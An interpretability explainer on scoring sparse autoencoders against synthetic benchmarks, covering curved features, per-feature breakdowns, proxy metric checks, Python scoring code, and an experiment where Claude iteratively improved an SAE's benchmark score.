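Bhalla and colleagues also use the signs of the couplings to identify the regime. Mostly positive couplings indicate capture, mostly negative ones indicate shattering, and a mix indicates dilution. This doesn't work well for centred shapes. In a perfect four-latent solution for a circle, opposite latents never fire together, so their couplings are negative even though nothing has shattered.

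The shapes in the benchmark also appear almost independently of one another, which makes grouping by firing easier. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested what happens when they don't. They used 64 segments and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four active per sample, and two grouping methods that also rely on the latents' activity:

| Unit scored | Mean $R^2$, independent features | Mean $R^2$, correlated features |
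|---|---|---|
| Single latent | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Group, first method (ValuePCA) | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Group, second method (partial correlation) | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Correlation between shapes removed most of the first method's advantage over single latents, probably because latents for different shapes look like parts of one shape when they fire together. Nobody has published the same test for the Ising method, so its success on independent shapes may not carry over to correlated ones.

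### How one curve can use up many latents

Splitting a circle into more pieces can lower an SAE's loss. Suppose the latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, and each point is reconstructed perfectly from its two nearest latents. The average L1 norm is then:

| Latents on the circle | Average L1 norm |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 |

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, under an L1 penalty, adding a latent that points between the axes lowers the loss. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) likewise found that the loss of L1 SAEs trained on a circle kept falling as the number of latents grew, until there were dozens.

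An SAE with a limited number of latents might therefore spend them on a common curve instead of on rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this as a choice of how many latents, $n_i$, to give each feature. The firing rate of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that extra latents keep helping a little for a long time. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

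$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found three million features, and the other 97 million latents all represented the curve.

The effect depends on whether the feature's strength varies. When Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, which matches the solution with a pair of opposite latents for each dimension. The encoder's fixed threshold probably explains this. On a circle of radius 1, a latent needs a threshold of 0.87 to fire only within 30° of its direction. With the same threshold, it fires within 64° at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.5.

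TopK SAEs have no fixed threshold. They keep the $k$ most active latents, so doubling the activation doesn't change which latents are kept. With one latent allowed per circle, going from 4 latents to 8 would reduce the unexplained variance from 18% to 5% at any radius. Varying strength may therefore not protect a TopK SAE whose $k$ is too low. Michaud and colleagues did not test this case, and the circles and spheres in the 48-shape benchmark have a constant radius. Adding variable strength to that benchmark, at several values of $k$, would test it.

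Whether SAEs on language models waste latents in this way is unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. They estimated an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 from the firing rates of Gemma Scope latents, which fall with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which makes $\alpha$ negative and puts these SAEs on the harmless side of the threshold. Neither estimate of $\alpha$ is reliable, because splitting curves into pieces would change the latents' firing rates. Near-identical decoder directions, which heavy splitting should produce, were uncommon in the Gemma Scope SAEs they examined.

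### What to report instead of MCC

For each curved feature, a tester should report how $R^2_G$ grows with the size of the group, how widely each latent in the group fires, and how many fire at once. An F1 score for the whole group shows whether the SAE detects that the feature is present at all. For this score, the group counts as firing when its combined output exceeds a threshold.

The function below builds the group by adding whichever latent improves the reconstruction most. It chooses latents on half the samples and scores them on the other half.

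```python
import torch

def group_r2(latents, decoder, truth, max_size=8):
    # Rows: samples that contain the shape.
    # truth: the shape's own contribution to each sample.
    half = len(truth) // 2
    z, z_test = latents[:half], latents[half:]
    rest, rest_test = truth[:half].clone(), truth[half:].clone()
    total = (rest_test - rest_test.mean(dim=0)).pow(2).sum()
    length_sq = decoder.pow(2).sum(dim=1)      # one direction per row
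    chosen, scores = [], []
    for _ in range(max_size):
        gain = (2 * z * (rest @ decoder.T) - z**2 * length_sq).sum(dim=0)
        for j in chosen:
            gain[j] = -torch.inf
        best = gain.argmax().item()
        chosen.append(best)
        rest -= z[:, best:best + 1] * decoder[best]
        rest_test -= z_test[:, best:best + 1] * decoder[best]
        scores.append((1 - rest_test.pow(2).sum() / total).item())
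    return chosen, scores
```

For a circle of constant radius, the expected values are:

| Solution | $R^2$, 1 latent | 2 latents | 4 latents | 8 latents | Spread | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite pairs | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 2 |
| The same, with every latent duplicated | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Seven latents, one per arc | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 1 |

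The second row is a simple case of dilution and the third of shattering. Their $R^2$ values are similar, but their spread values clearly differ. Single latents score badly in such tests, as the first column shows, because no non-negative latent can explain more than a quarter of the variance on a centred circle. Running the same function on an SAE with random weights gives a baseline for the scores.

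Matching one unit to one feature makes sense again if the unit has several dimensions. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group latents into blocks, keep the blocks with the largest combined output and allow negative values within them. On their version of the synthetic shapes, single blocks reached an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for a TopK SAE and 0.99 for an ideal solution.

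But blocks can split a shape between them. Jerpelea and Ananthram obtained an average of only 0.77 on their data, although they used twice as many blocks as features and gave each block three dimensions. They therefore also counted how many blocks each feature needed to reach an $R^2$ of 0.8. Across ten seeds, features needed one block, two blocks or more than eight, and the number often changed between seeds for the same feature. Every feature needed only one block in at least one run, so a single block was able to learn each shape.

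## Breaking an average score down by structure

The published scores on SynthSAEBench-16k are averages over thousands of latents. They are precise enough to rank SAE designs, but the same average can come from thousands of slightly flawed latents or from a small group that fails badly. An experimenter has to group the features by structure and score each group separately to find out which structure causes the errors.

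### The main comparison

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples per SAE. They varied L0 from 15 to 45 and trained five seeds at each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, with a peak of about 0.88, and the highest MCC, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but the lowest F1. The choice of seed hardly mattered. In the figures they published for two values of L0, the standard deviation of F1 across seeds is always below 0.005.

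| SAE | F1 at L0 = 20 | F1 at L0 = 25 | MCC at L0 = 20 | MCC at L0 = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.860 | 0.879 | 0.746 | 0.793 |
| JumpReLU | 0.824 | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.753 |
| BatchTopK | 0.818 | 0.732 | 0.753 | 0.757 |
| Standard L1 | 0.578 | 0.556 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.444 | 0.446 | 0.675 | 0.693 |

Matryoshka's lead depends on the L0. Its F1 is 0.15 ahead of the next-best design at an L0 of 25, but only 0.04 ahead at 20, where BatchTopK's MCC is slightly higher than Matryoshka's. Dead latents probably explain why Matryoshka does worse at 20. According to Chanin's later audit, the F1 of the other four designs falls steadily as L0 rises from 15 to 45, while Matryoshka's peaks between 25 and 30. Matryoshka's F1 is therefore less than 0.06 ahead of JumpReLU's when each design uses its own best L0.

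A higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision. Simple counting explains much of this trade-off. On average, about 25 of the 4,096 most frequent features are active in a sample. Suppose an SAE has one latent for each of them and an L0 of $K$. Counted over all firings together, its scores cannot exceed

$$\text{recall} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{K}{25}\right), \qquad \text{precision} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{25}{K}\right)$$

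With an L0 of 15, the SAE misses at least 40% of the true firings. With an L0 of 45, at least 44% of its latents' firings are false.

The first limit, which caps recall at 0.6, and the published F1 can both be right because the published scores average over latents. A latent for a feature that fires in 0.2% of samples counts as much as one for a feature that fires in 40%. BatchTopK has a mean F1 of 0.82 at an L0 of 20, and if its F1 falls steadily as L0 rises, it is at least as high at 15. A mean F1 of 0.82 requires a mean recall of at least 0.69, even with perfect precision. For the mean over latents to exceed the limit, the missed firings must belong disproportionately to the most frequent features.

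Those features are the general ones at the top of the trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that absorption is why some designs do better at an L0 of 20 than at 25. When an SAE's specific latents also encode part of the general features, it needs fewer active latents, so a higher L0 only adds false firings. This fits the counting argument, but the averages can't confirm it. Measuring recall separately at each level of the trees would test it directly.

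### What a mean over latents hides

The generator assigns features to the trees level by level, starting with the most frequent. If an SAE's 4,096 latents represent the 4,096 most frequent features, these consist of all the features on the first three levels and some from the last. The rates in the table are calculations from the published settings, not measurements:

| Tree level | Features | Share of the 4,096 | Firing rate of each feature | Share of all firings |
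|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 3% | 3.3% to 40% | 33% |
| Second | 512 | 12.5% | 0.8% to 3.5% | 29% |
| Third | 2,048 | 50% | 0.2% to 0.9% | 29% |
| Last (part) | 1,408 | 34% | 0.1% to 0.2% | 9% |

Suppose an SAE starts with perfect recall, and then every root latent begins to miss half of its feature's firings. The mean recall over latents falls by only

$$0.5 \times \frac{128}{4096} = 0.016$$

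This is less than the difference that five units of L0 can make, although the SAE now misses about 16% of all firings.

Similarly, Matryoshka's F1 of 0.88 could describe very different SAEs:

- Every latent has an F1 of 0.88.
- 80% of latents have an F1 of 0.98 and the rest have 0.48.
- The 640 latents for the top two levels have an F1 of 0.30 and all the others have 0.99.

The third SAE would be useless for detecting general concepts but nearly perfect for someone who needs only the specific ones. The features it detects badly account for 62% of all firings.

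MCC has the same problem. When a third-level feature fires, one of its four children nearly always fires too. For 1,696 of the 2,048 third-level features, none of the children is among the top 4,096, so the SAE has no latents for them. By the earlier formula for hedging, each child contributes about 0.25 to the parent's latent, which lowers its cosine similarity with the parent to roughly $1/\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.25^2} = 0.89$. If every other latent were perfect, the MCC would still be about 0.96. But the decoder that Chanin trained on the true feature strengths reached only 0.87, so the missing children are probably not the only cause of tilted directions. That decoder's similarities at each level would show where the remaining error lies.

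Averages also make improvements hard to interpret. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, an AI system raised the F1 of a Matryoshka SAE from 0.88 to 0.97. One of its changes gives more weight to samples with a large loss, an idea from a paper on rare concepts. Another sorts the latents by firing frequency before computing the nested losses. Both could affect rare and common features differently, but the post gives only overall scores.

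A commenter on the post reported an even higher F1 of 0.989 with a method that switches off unnecessary latents after encoding. For each active latent $j$, it computes

$$s_j = w_j \cdot (a - \hat{a}) + f_j \|w_j\|^2$$

$s_j$ is the dot product of the latent's decoder direction with the error that would remain if the latent were off. If $s_j$ is below a threshold, the method sets the latent to zero. Because this step can only remove firings, it can raise precision but not recall. It could also remove correct but weak firings, which would lower recall for features whose strength varies a lot.

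### Which breakdowns exist

Most published breakdowns group features by how often they fire. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* plots recovery against firing rate for independent features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that frequency affects how well SAEs trained from different seeds agree, on both synthetic data and a language model.

Song and colleagues measure agreement between two SAEs by computing the MCC between their decoders, which doesn't require known features. They checked the method on 16 synthetic features in eight dimensions, with five seeds. Agreement between seeds followed the same trend as the MCC with the true features, which reached 0.97 for TopK SAEs and 0.63 for standard ones. However, 16 random directions in eight dimensions would have an MCC of about 0.6 with the true features, so the standard SAEs had learned almost nothing.

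*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* divides features into four groups by firing rate and strength, which would be a more useful breakdown. The paper defines a recovery rate for each group but gives no results, because its new SAE design did not yet train well on the synthetic data. The BatchTopK SAE used for comparison explained about 99% of the variance, but the paper doesn't report how many features that SAE recovered in any group.

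In the audit, Chanin tested whether proxy metrics, including TPP, rise with MCC on SynthSAEBench. He ran the test separately for features among the top 4,096, for which the SAE should have latents, and for the remaining 12,288. A good metric should rise with MCC on the first group and show no relation to it on the second.

| Version of SynthSAEBench | TPP's rank correlation with MCC, top 4,096 features | The same, other features |
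|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Firing rates halved | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Firing rates 1.5 times as high | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Strengths 2.5 times as variable | 0.75 | −0.03 |

On the standard version, TPP correlated more strongly with MCC for the features that the SAE should not represent than for those it should, but the order was reversed on all three variants. Chanin suggested that the result on the standard version might arise because TPP measures how the SAE mixes the two groups. Each variant had only nine SAEs (five trained, three deliberately damaged and one perfect), so the individual correlations are uncertain. Even so, the reversal is a good reason to repeat a difference between groups on other data before explaining it.

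Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report every F1 and MCC on SynthSAEBench as a single average. To test correlation, strength and depth, they change the whole data set and compare these averages. Breaking the scores down by tree level, strength or correlation is still a proposal, as are the procedure and the diagnostic table below.

### Scoring each feature

Unlike the standard F1, which averages over latents, a breakdown should start from the features and give a missing one a score of zero. The function below matches latents to features one to one, as MCC does, and returns the scores of every feature:

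```python
import numpy as np
import torch
from scipy.optimize import linear_sum_assignment

def score_features(decoder, directions, batches):  # one direction per row
    w = torch.nn.functional.normalize(decoder, dim=1)
    d = torch.nn.functional.normalize(directions, dim=1)
    sim = (w @ d.T).abs().detach().cpu().numpy()
    lat, feat = linear_sum_assignment(sim, maximize=True)
    n = len(directions)
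    hits, true, fired, cosine = (np.zeros(n) for _ in range(4))
    cosine[feat] = sim[lat, feat]
    for latents, strengths in batches:             # one row per sample
        z = (latents > 0).cpu().numpy()[:, lat]
        c = (strengths > 0).cpu().numpy()
        true += c.sum(axis=0)
        fired[feat] += z.sum(axis=0)
        hits[feat] += (z & c[:, feat]).sum(axis=0)
    return {
        "cosine": cosine,
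        "precision": hits / np.maximum(fired, 1),
        "recall": hits / np.maximum(true, 1),
        "f1": 2 * hits / np.maximum(true + fired, 1),
        "firings": true,
    }

level = np.repeat([0, 1, 2, 3, 4], [128, 512, 2048, 8192, 5504])

def by_group(scores, groups, name="recall"):
    for g in np.unique(groups):
        m = groups == g
        s, n = scores[name][m], scores["firings"][m]
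        print(g, s.mean(), np.average(s, weights=n),
              np.quantile(s, [0.1, 0.5, 0.9]))
```

The array `level` assigns a label to each feature in the standard benchmark, and features outside the trees are labeled 4. For each group, the second function prints the mean over features, the mean weighted by firings, and three quantiles.

The mean that weights every feature equally suits someone who wants a catalogue of the model's concepts, while the mean weighted by firings makes more sense for explaining what is active on a typical input. The quantiles show whether a group's latents are all mediocre or a mix of excellent and useless ones.

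Tree level is the easiest grouping. The others need more care:

1. Measured firing rates span several orders of magnitude, so they suit bands of equal ratio, such as 0.1% to 0.3% and 0.3% to 1%.
2. Mean strength is no use on the standard benchmark, because among the top 4,096 features it falls only from 5.0 to 4.75, in step with the firing rate. The spread of strength is a better choice because the generator draws it at random for each feature.
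3. For correlation, the most relevant quantity is how much hedging to expect. For each feature, the experimenter can compute the hedging coefficient $\beta$ with every feature that has no latent, add up the squares and group features by the total.

For Matryoshka SAEs, it also helps to group features by which nested group their latents are in. The benchmark's first three levels end at features 128, 640 and 2,688, but the standard SAE's nested groups end at latents 128, 512 and 2,048. If the latents follow the same order as the features, 128 second-level features share a nested group with third-level ones. If those 128 score lower than the other second-level features, that would suggest that Matryoshka's performance depends on the group sizes.

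### How large a difference must be

The experimenter should repeat the whole breakdown for every seed and report the spread of each group's mean. Chanin gives a formula for the smallest difference between two SAEs that $S$ runs of each can establish with 95% confidence:

$$|\Delta| = t_{0.025,\,2S-2} \cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ is a value from Student's t-distribution. Chanin derived the formula for repeated scoring of the same SAE, but it applies equally to repeated training. With five seeds, the smallest difference is about 1.46 times $s$, and with three it is 2.27 times $s$. The audit's rounded multipliers, 1.0 and 1.6, are lower than its formula gives. If overall F1 has a standard deviation of 0.002, five seeds are therefore enough to establish a difference of 0.003.

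The smaller the groups, the larger a difference between them must be to stand out from sampling error. Dividing each tree level into three bands by spread of strength and three by correlation gives 36 groups, and those for the roots contain about 14 features each. If F1 varies between features with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the mean is 0.05 for 14 features and 0.005 for 1,408. This error matters for conclusions about hierarchical data in general, because another random model would have different roots. Features in the same tree also depend on each other, so the experimenter should estimate the error by resampling whole trees, of which there are only 128.

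A breakdown also creates many chances to find a difference by accident. With four tree levels and three bands each for rate, spread and correlation, there are 13 groups. Comparing five designs in pairs gives ten comparisons per group, so 130 in total. If no real differences existed, testing at the 95% level would still produce six or seven false positives. Dividing the 5% error rate by 130 corrects for this, but with five seeds it raises the threshold from 1.46 to about 3.7 standard deviations. It is often better to look for differences in one set of runs, pick two or three, and test only those on new seeds.

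### Rerunning with one structure removed

A difference between groups doesn't show what caused it. On the standard benchmark, tree level and firing rate are almost the same variable, as the ranges in the earlier table show. If last-level features have low recall, the cause could be their depth, their rarity or both, and regrouping the same data can't separate these explanations.

To separate the effect of the tree structure from that of firing rate, the experimenter has to generate new data. One option is a control in which the features fire independently, each at the rate it had in the trees. The features keep their old labels, so "root" now means a feature with the same direction and rate as before but no children. If recall on the roots rises from 0.7 to 1.0 in the control while the SAE's design, width and L0 stay the same, the tree structure caused the loss. If last-level features do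 equally badly in both data sets, their rarity is the more likely cause. If both data sets use the same directions, the experimenter can compare them feature by feature, but should check that the directions are identical, since changing the configuration may change the ones the generator draws.

Removing one structure may give a misleading answer if two structures interact. Testing for this takes four data sets: one with both structures, one with each alone, and one with neither. The numbers here are invented to show the calculation:

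| | No trees | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Correlation | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Each number is the mean F1 of the roots. Correlation lowers this score by 0.01 without trees and by 0.10 with them, and the interaction is the difference between these effects, 0.09. If researchers only removed correlation from the full benchmark, they would attribute to it a loss that mostly depends on the trees.

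An interaction is harder to measure than a simple difference because it combines the errors of four means instead of two. With the same number of seeds, its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. Comparing all five designs on four data sets with five seeds each would take 100 training runs, or roughly 33 to 50 hours on one H100 at the training times reported earlier. Testing only the two designs whose breakdowns differ most would take 40 runs.

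### From symptom to test

The table lists patterns that a breakdown might show, each with a rerun that could confirm the suspected cause. All other settings should stay the same in the rerun.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| General features have low recall, but only when a child is present | Absorption | Remove gating and keep the firing rates; recall should recover |
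| Latents fire correctly, but their directions contain features that have no latent | Hedging | Train an SAE with a latent for every feature; the directions should straighten |
| Precision is low in every group, but recall is high | L0 too high | Lower the L0 in small steps; precision should rise before recall falls |
| Recall is low in every group, but precision is high | L0 too low | Raise the L0; recall should rise |
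| Rare features have low recall and low cosine similarity at every tree level | Too few training examples | Train longer, or give all features the same rate |
| Features with a wide spread of strength have good directions but low recall | Interference hides weak firings | Give every firing the same strength, or add dimensions |
| A group contains some excellent latents and many features with a score near zero | Dead or duplicate latents | Count both, then retrain with a stronger auxiliary loss |
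| Matryoshka scores change abruptly at the edge of a nested group | Group sizes | Retrain with different or random sizes |
| Reconstruction is good, but cosine similarity is low in every group | The encoder fits interference | Add dimensions; reconstruction should get worse while similarity improves |

Low recall on the roots could come from absorption or from an L0 that is too low, and a low L0 encourages absorption. It is easier to test the L0 first, by raising it, because this needs no new data. If recall on the roots stays low even when the SAE has more active latents than the data has active features, a low L0 can't be the cause, and the next step is to remove gating.

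## Checking whether a synthetic result holds on language models

A cause confirmed on synthetic data may not operate in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are nevertheless confident that performance on SynthSAEBench "transfers to results on real LLM SAEs", because SAEs on the benchmark show five patterns that researchers had already seen on language models.

### Five patterns that match

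The patterns differ in how much their agreement proves, because some would appear on almost any data.

| Pattern known from language models | Result on SynthSAEBench | Other reasons to expect a match |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite mediocre reconstruction | Highest peak F1 and MCC, low explained variance | The data contain the hierarchies that Matryoshka training targets |
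| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on SAEBench | Highest explained variance, lowest F1 | None obvious |
| SAE latents classify worse than supervised probes | F1 of 0.88 against 0.97 | Only the probes learn from labels |
| A higher L0 raises recall and lowers precision | The same | Simple counting predicts it |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally | Almost the same F1 at an L0 of 20 and 25 | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for the synthetic data |

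The Matching Pursuit result is the best evidence, since no part of the generator was designed to produce it. The Matryoshka result depends more on the choice of data. In the earlier test with 3,200 independent features, Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the features, while TopK SAEs recovered nearly all of them.

All five patterns were also known before the benchmark existed, and its designers wanted it to behave realistically. A synthetic model can reproduce patterns its designers already knew and still mispredict new ones. A better test is to score an SAE design on synthetic data before anyone has tried it on a language model, then check whether the result holds there. Only a few such cases exist, and judging them requires proxy metrics that can detect a real improvement.

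### Comparing proxy metrics with the truth

If a new design does well on synthetic features but not on SAEBench, the problem could be in either the design or the metric. In the May 2026 audit, Chanin tested the metrics on SynthSAEBench. He trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents, covering five designs at seven values of L0, and compared how each proxy ranked them with how MCC and F1 did.

This required synthetic versions of the proxy tasks:

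- Sparse probing had 92 tasks, such as detecting whether feature 1,347 fires. Some tasks combined two or three features with "and" or "or", because a concept like "the letter L" may correspond to two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter.
- TPP used 60 groups of four sibling features in place of four professions.
- SCR used pairs of features from different trees, one in the role of profession and the other in the role of gender. Only 9 to 12 pairs per run fired together often enough.

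Automated interpretation needs text and RAVEL needs a language model to edit, so neither has a synthetic version.

The table gives rank correlations across the 35 SAEs. "Frequent" features are the 4,096 most common. Tasks on the rarer features are again a negative control.

| Proxy | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single frequent features, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.31 |
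| Sparse probing, single frequent features, 16 latents | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, frequent and rare features combined, 16 latents | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, single rare features, 16 latents (control) | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| TPP, frequent features, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, frequent features, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | 0.41 |
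| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Chanin uses a lenient rule that counts a proxy as successful if it tracks either MCC or F1. Sparse probing passes because it tracks MCC, even though MCC measures decoder directions and sparse probing doesn't use them. A probe learns its own threshold for each latent, so superfluous weak firings barely affect its score. They don't affect MCC either, but they do lower F1. A change that mainly removes false firings could therefore raise F1 a lot on synthetic data and barely change the most reliable language-model metric.

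Sparse probing accuracy also saturates too early to distinguish between SAEs. With 16 latents, accuracy on single frequent features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR had worse problems. Chanin scored the artificial SAE with perfect directions and perfect firings, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it at the standard setting of ten removed latents. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score lower, possibly because a good SAE stores each concept in a single latent. Removing 500 of 4,096 latents to erase "gender" may also remove the only latent for "profession", whereas an SAE that spreads "profession" over many latents keeps some of it. Counting how often the removed latents include the one for the concept that should be kept would test this explanation.

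Even a technical setting changed the result. When Chanin raised the batch size for training SCR's internal classifier from 16 to 64, the correlation with MCC fell from 0.79 to 0.54. (These figures include the oracle and three deliberately damaged SAEs, and come from a single set of tasks.)

### What the variant models add

An appendix to the audit repeats the test on the three variants of SynthSAEBench mentioned earlier, with five trained SAEs and one set of tasks for each. The correlations with MCC among the trained SAEs were:

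| Version | SCR, 10 latents removed | Sparse probing, single frequent features, 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (35 SAEs) | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Strengths 2.5 times as variable | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Firing rates halved | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Firing rates 1.5 times as high | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Chanin takes the range of SCR's correlations, from 0.90 to −0.10, as a sign that SCR is unreliable, and argues that noise from sampling the tasks can't explain it. But five SAEs are very few for a rank correlation. By a rough calculation, if the true correlation were 0.65 on every variant, a value of −0.10 or lower would still appear about one time in ten, and there were three variants. Sparse probing's correlation varied just as much, from 0.00 to 1.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to an irregular relation between MCC and L0 on that variant, which may be right, but a similar irregularity could explain SCR's −0.10.

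Including the oracle and the damaged SAEs makes the contrast clearer. With the higher firing rates, the correlation is then 0.13 for SCR and 1.00 for sparse probing. Still, the strongest evidence against SCR comes from the 35 SAEs on the standard version and the oracle's poor rank.

The variants also weaken the case for sparse probing. On the standard version, including the artificial SAEs, sparse probing scores on rare features correlated with MCC at only 0.23, as expected of a negative control. The correlation rose to 0.67 when strengths varied more and to 0.73 when firing rates were higher. According to Chanin, a probe can detect rare features through latents for correlated ones if the rare features fire often enough.

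Using SynthSAEBench to choose metrics for checking SynthSAEBench is somewhat circular. If the benchmark is unlike a language model, its results about the metrics may not carry over to language models either. The audit's tests on Gemma-2-2B provide independent support, because there too SCR got worse during training and sae-probes was among the most stable metrics.

### Letting Claude improve the score

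*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*, which Chanin published in March 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to use synthetic scores to improve SAEs. Chanin ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in a loop with a file of instructions. In each round, Claude picked an idea, wrote the code, trained an SAE for about 20 minutes and wrote a report. Chanin occasionally added or removed ideas.

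Claude started from the Matryoshka SAE, the best design in the benchmark's paper. Overnight, F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95, and within another day it reached 0.97, about the level of the supervised probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. Five changes produced the gain:

| Change | Effect | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing $k$ | Training starts with more active latents than the target and reduces them gradually | An option in Chanin's code that Claude tried unprompted |
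| Blocked gradients | The first 128 latents no longer learn from the errors of the 512 and 2,048 groups, but still learn from the full SAE's error | An option in the code, with a hint from Chanin |
| LISTA encoder | The encoder corrects its first answer once | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
| Tilted loss | Samples with large errors get slightly more weight | Claude, from a paper on rare concepts |
| Sorted latents | The most frequent latents go into the smallest nested groups | Chanin's idea, which Claude implemented |

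The post credits LISTA with a few percentage points and calls the tilted loss a very minor improvement, but doesn't report the effect of each change on its own.

### How the one-step LISTA encoder works

Classical sparse coding searches for the active directions separately for each input. One standard method, ISTA, starts with rough latent values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all and sets the small ones to zero. LISTA, a neural network that Gregor and LeCun proposed in 2010, learns the matrices used in these steps. According to *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), LISTA's solution after 10 to 20 steps is as good as one that takes more than 100 steps without the learned matrices.

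The connection to SAEs is close. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that if the latents cannot be negative and the starting values are learnable, LISTA has the same form as an SAE with ReLU. Chanin likewise describes an ordinary SAE as a single step of LISTA. Claude's version adds one correction:

1. Compute the weighted sums $h$ as usual, and keep the largest as the latents $f$.
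2. Reconstruct the activation from $f$ and find the remaining error.
3. Pass this error through the same encoder matrix, multiply the result by $\eta = 0.3$ and add it to $h$.
4. Keep the largest values of the corrected sums.

Leaving out the biases, step 3 is

$$h' = h + \eta \, W_{\text{enc}}(a - W_{\text{dec}} f)$$

In the triangle example, an ordinary encoder misses feature 2 in the activation (1.5, 0.87), leaving an error of (0, 0.87). The encoder maps this error to 0 for latent 1 and 0.75 for latent 2. Adding $\eta = 0.3$ times these values to the latents raises latent 2 from 0 to 0.23, so it fires, and the squared error falls from 0.75 to 0.46. With $\eta = 1$, the squared error would fall to 0.19.

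With more than three corrections, or with a learned $\eta$ or separate matrices for each step, explained variance rose but the latents tracked the true features less well. Chanin interprets this as overfitting, like that of Matching Pursuit. His pseudo-code suggests another possible cause, because it subtracts each new reconstruction from the previous error instead of the original activation. This makes no difference with one correction. But if the first correction makes the latents exactly right, the second subtracts the correct reconstruction from the error of the initial encoding, when the error should now be zero. This leaves the negative of the initial reconstruction, which pushes the latents away from the correct answer. If the actual code does the same, the experiments with more steps did not test LISTA properly.

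### What happened on language models

On language models, the encoder with $\eta = 0.3$ seemed to break. With smaller values, Chanin could not distinguish any effect from noise. He estimates that a proper evaluation of one change can easily cost over $1,000 in compute, because it needs several seeds and several values of L0.

The post doesn't explain the failure. In classical ISTA, the largest safe step depends on how strongly the dictionary's directions overlap, so a step size $\eta$ tuned on one data set may be too large for another. Training on SynthSAEBench at 256 and 1,536 dimensions with $\eta$ kept at 0.3 would test this with little compute. If the encoder also fails there, the problem is that this value of $\eta$ doesn't generalise. If it works at both sizes, the language model probably has some property that the benchmark lacks.

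Chanin thought sorting the latents by frequency was "almost certainly" an improvement, but he had not yet shown this on a language model.

### Removing latents that do not help

The F1 of 0.989 mentioned earlier came from Bart Bussmann, who co-authored the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAE papers. His own group of Claude agents had worked on the same benchmark two weeks before. Their method, leave-one-out refinement, switches off any active latent whose score $s_j$ falls below a threshold. It needs no training and removes about a third of the active latents.

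A small example shows why this can work better than a threshold on the latents themselves. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.15, and the encoder and decoder both use their true directions:

| Active features | Output of latent 2 | Score $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 with strength 4 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Feature 1 with strength 2 and feature 2 with strength 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

In the first row, all of latent 2's output is interference. Its output is the same in both rows, so no threshold on that output can separate the two rows. The score subtracts what latent 1 explains, so a threshold of 0.1 on the score removes the false firing and keeps the true one.

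The method does not change the decoder directions, so it cannot improve MCC. Bussmann had not tested it on SAEBench. If the method mainly removes false firings, much of the benefit may not show up in sparse probing scores, for the same reason that those scores track F1 poorly.

### Two kinds of overfitting to a benchmark

One commenter on the post objected that Claude had optimised directly on the test. An AI system can try far more ideas than a person, and the best of many noisy results looks good by chance. In the commenter's work on automated probe research, a large early gain came from "climbing randomness", so that team reported its main results on separate held-out data. Chanin agreed that his study probably had the same problem.

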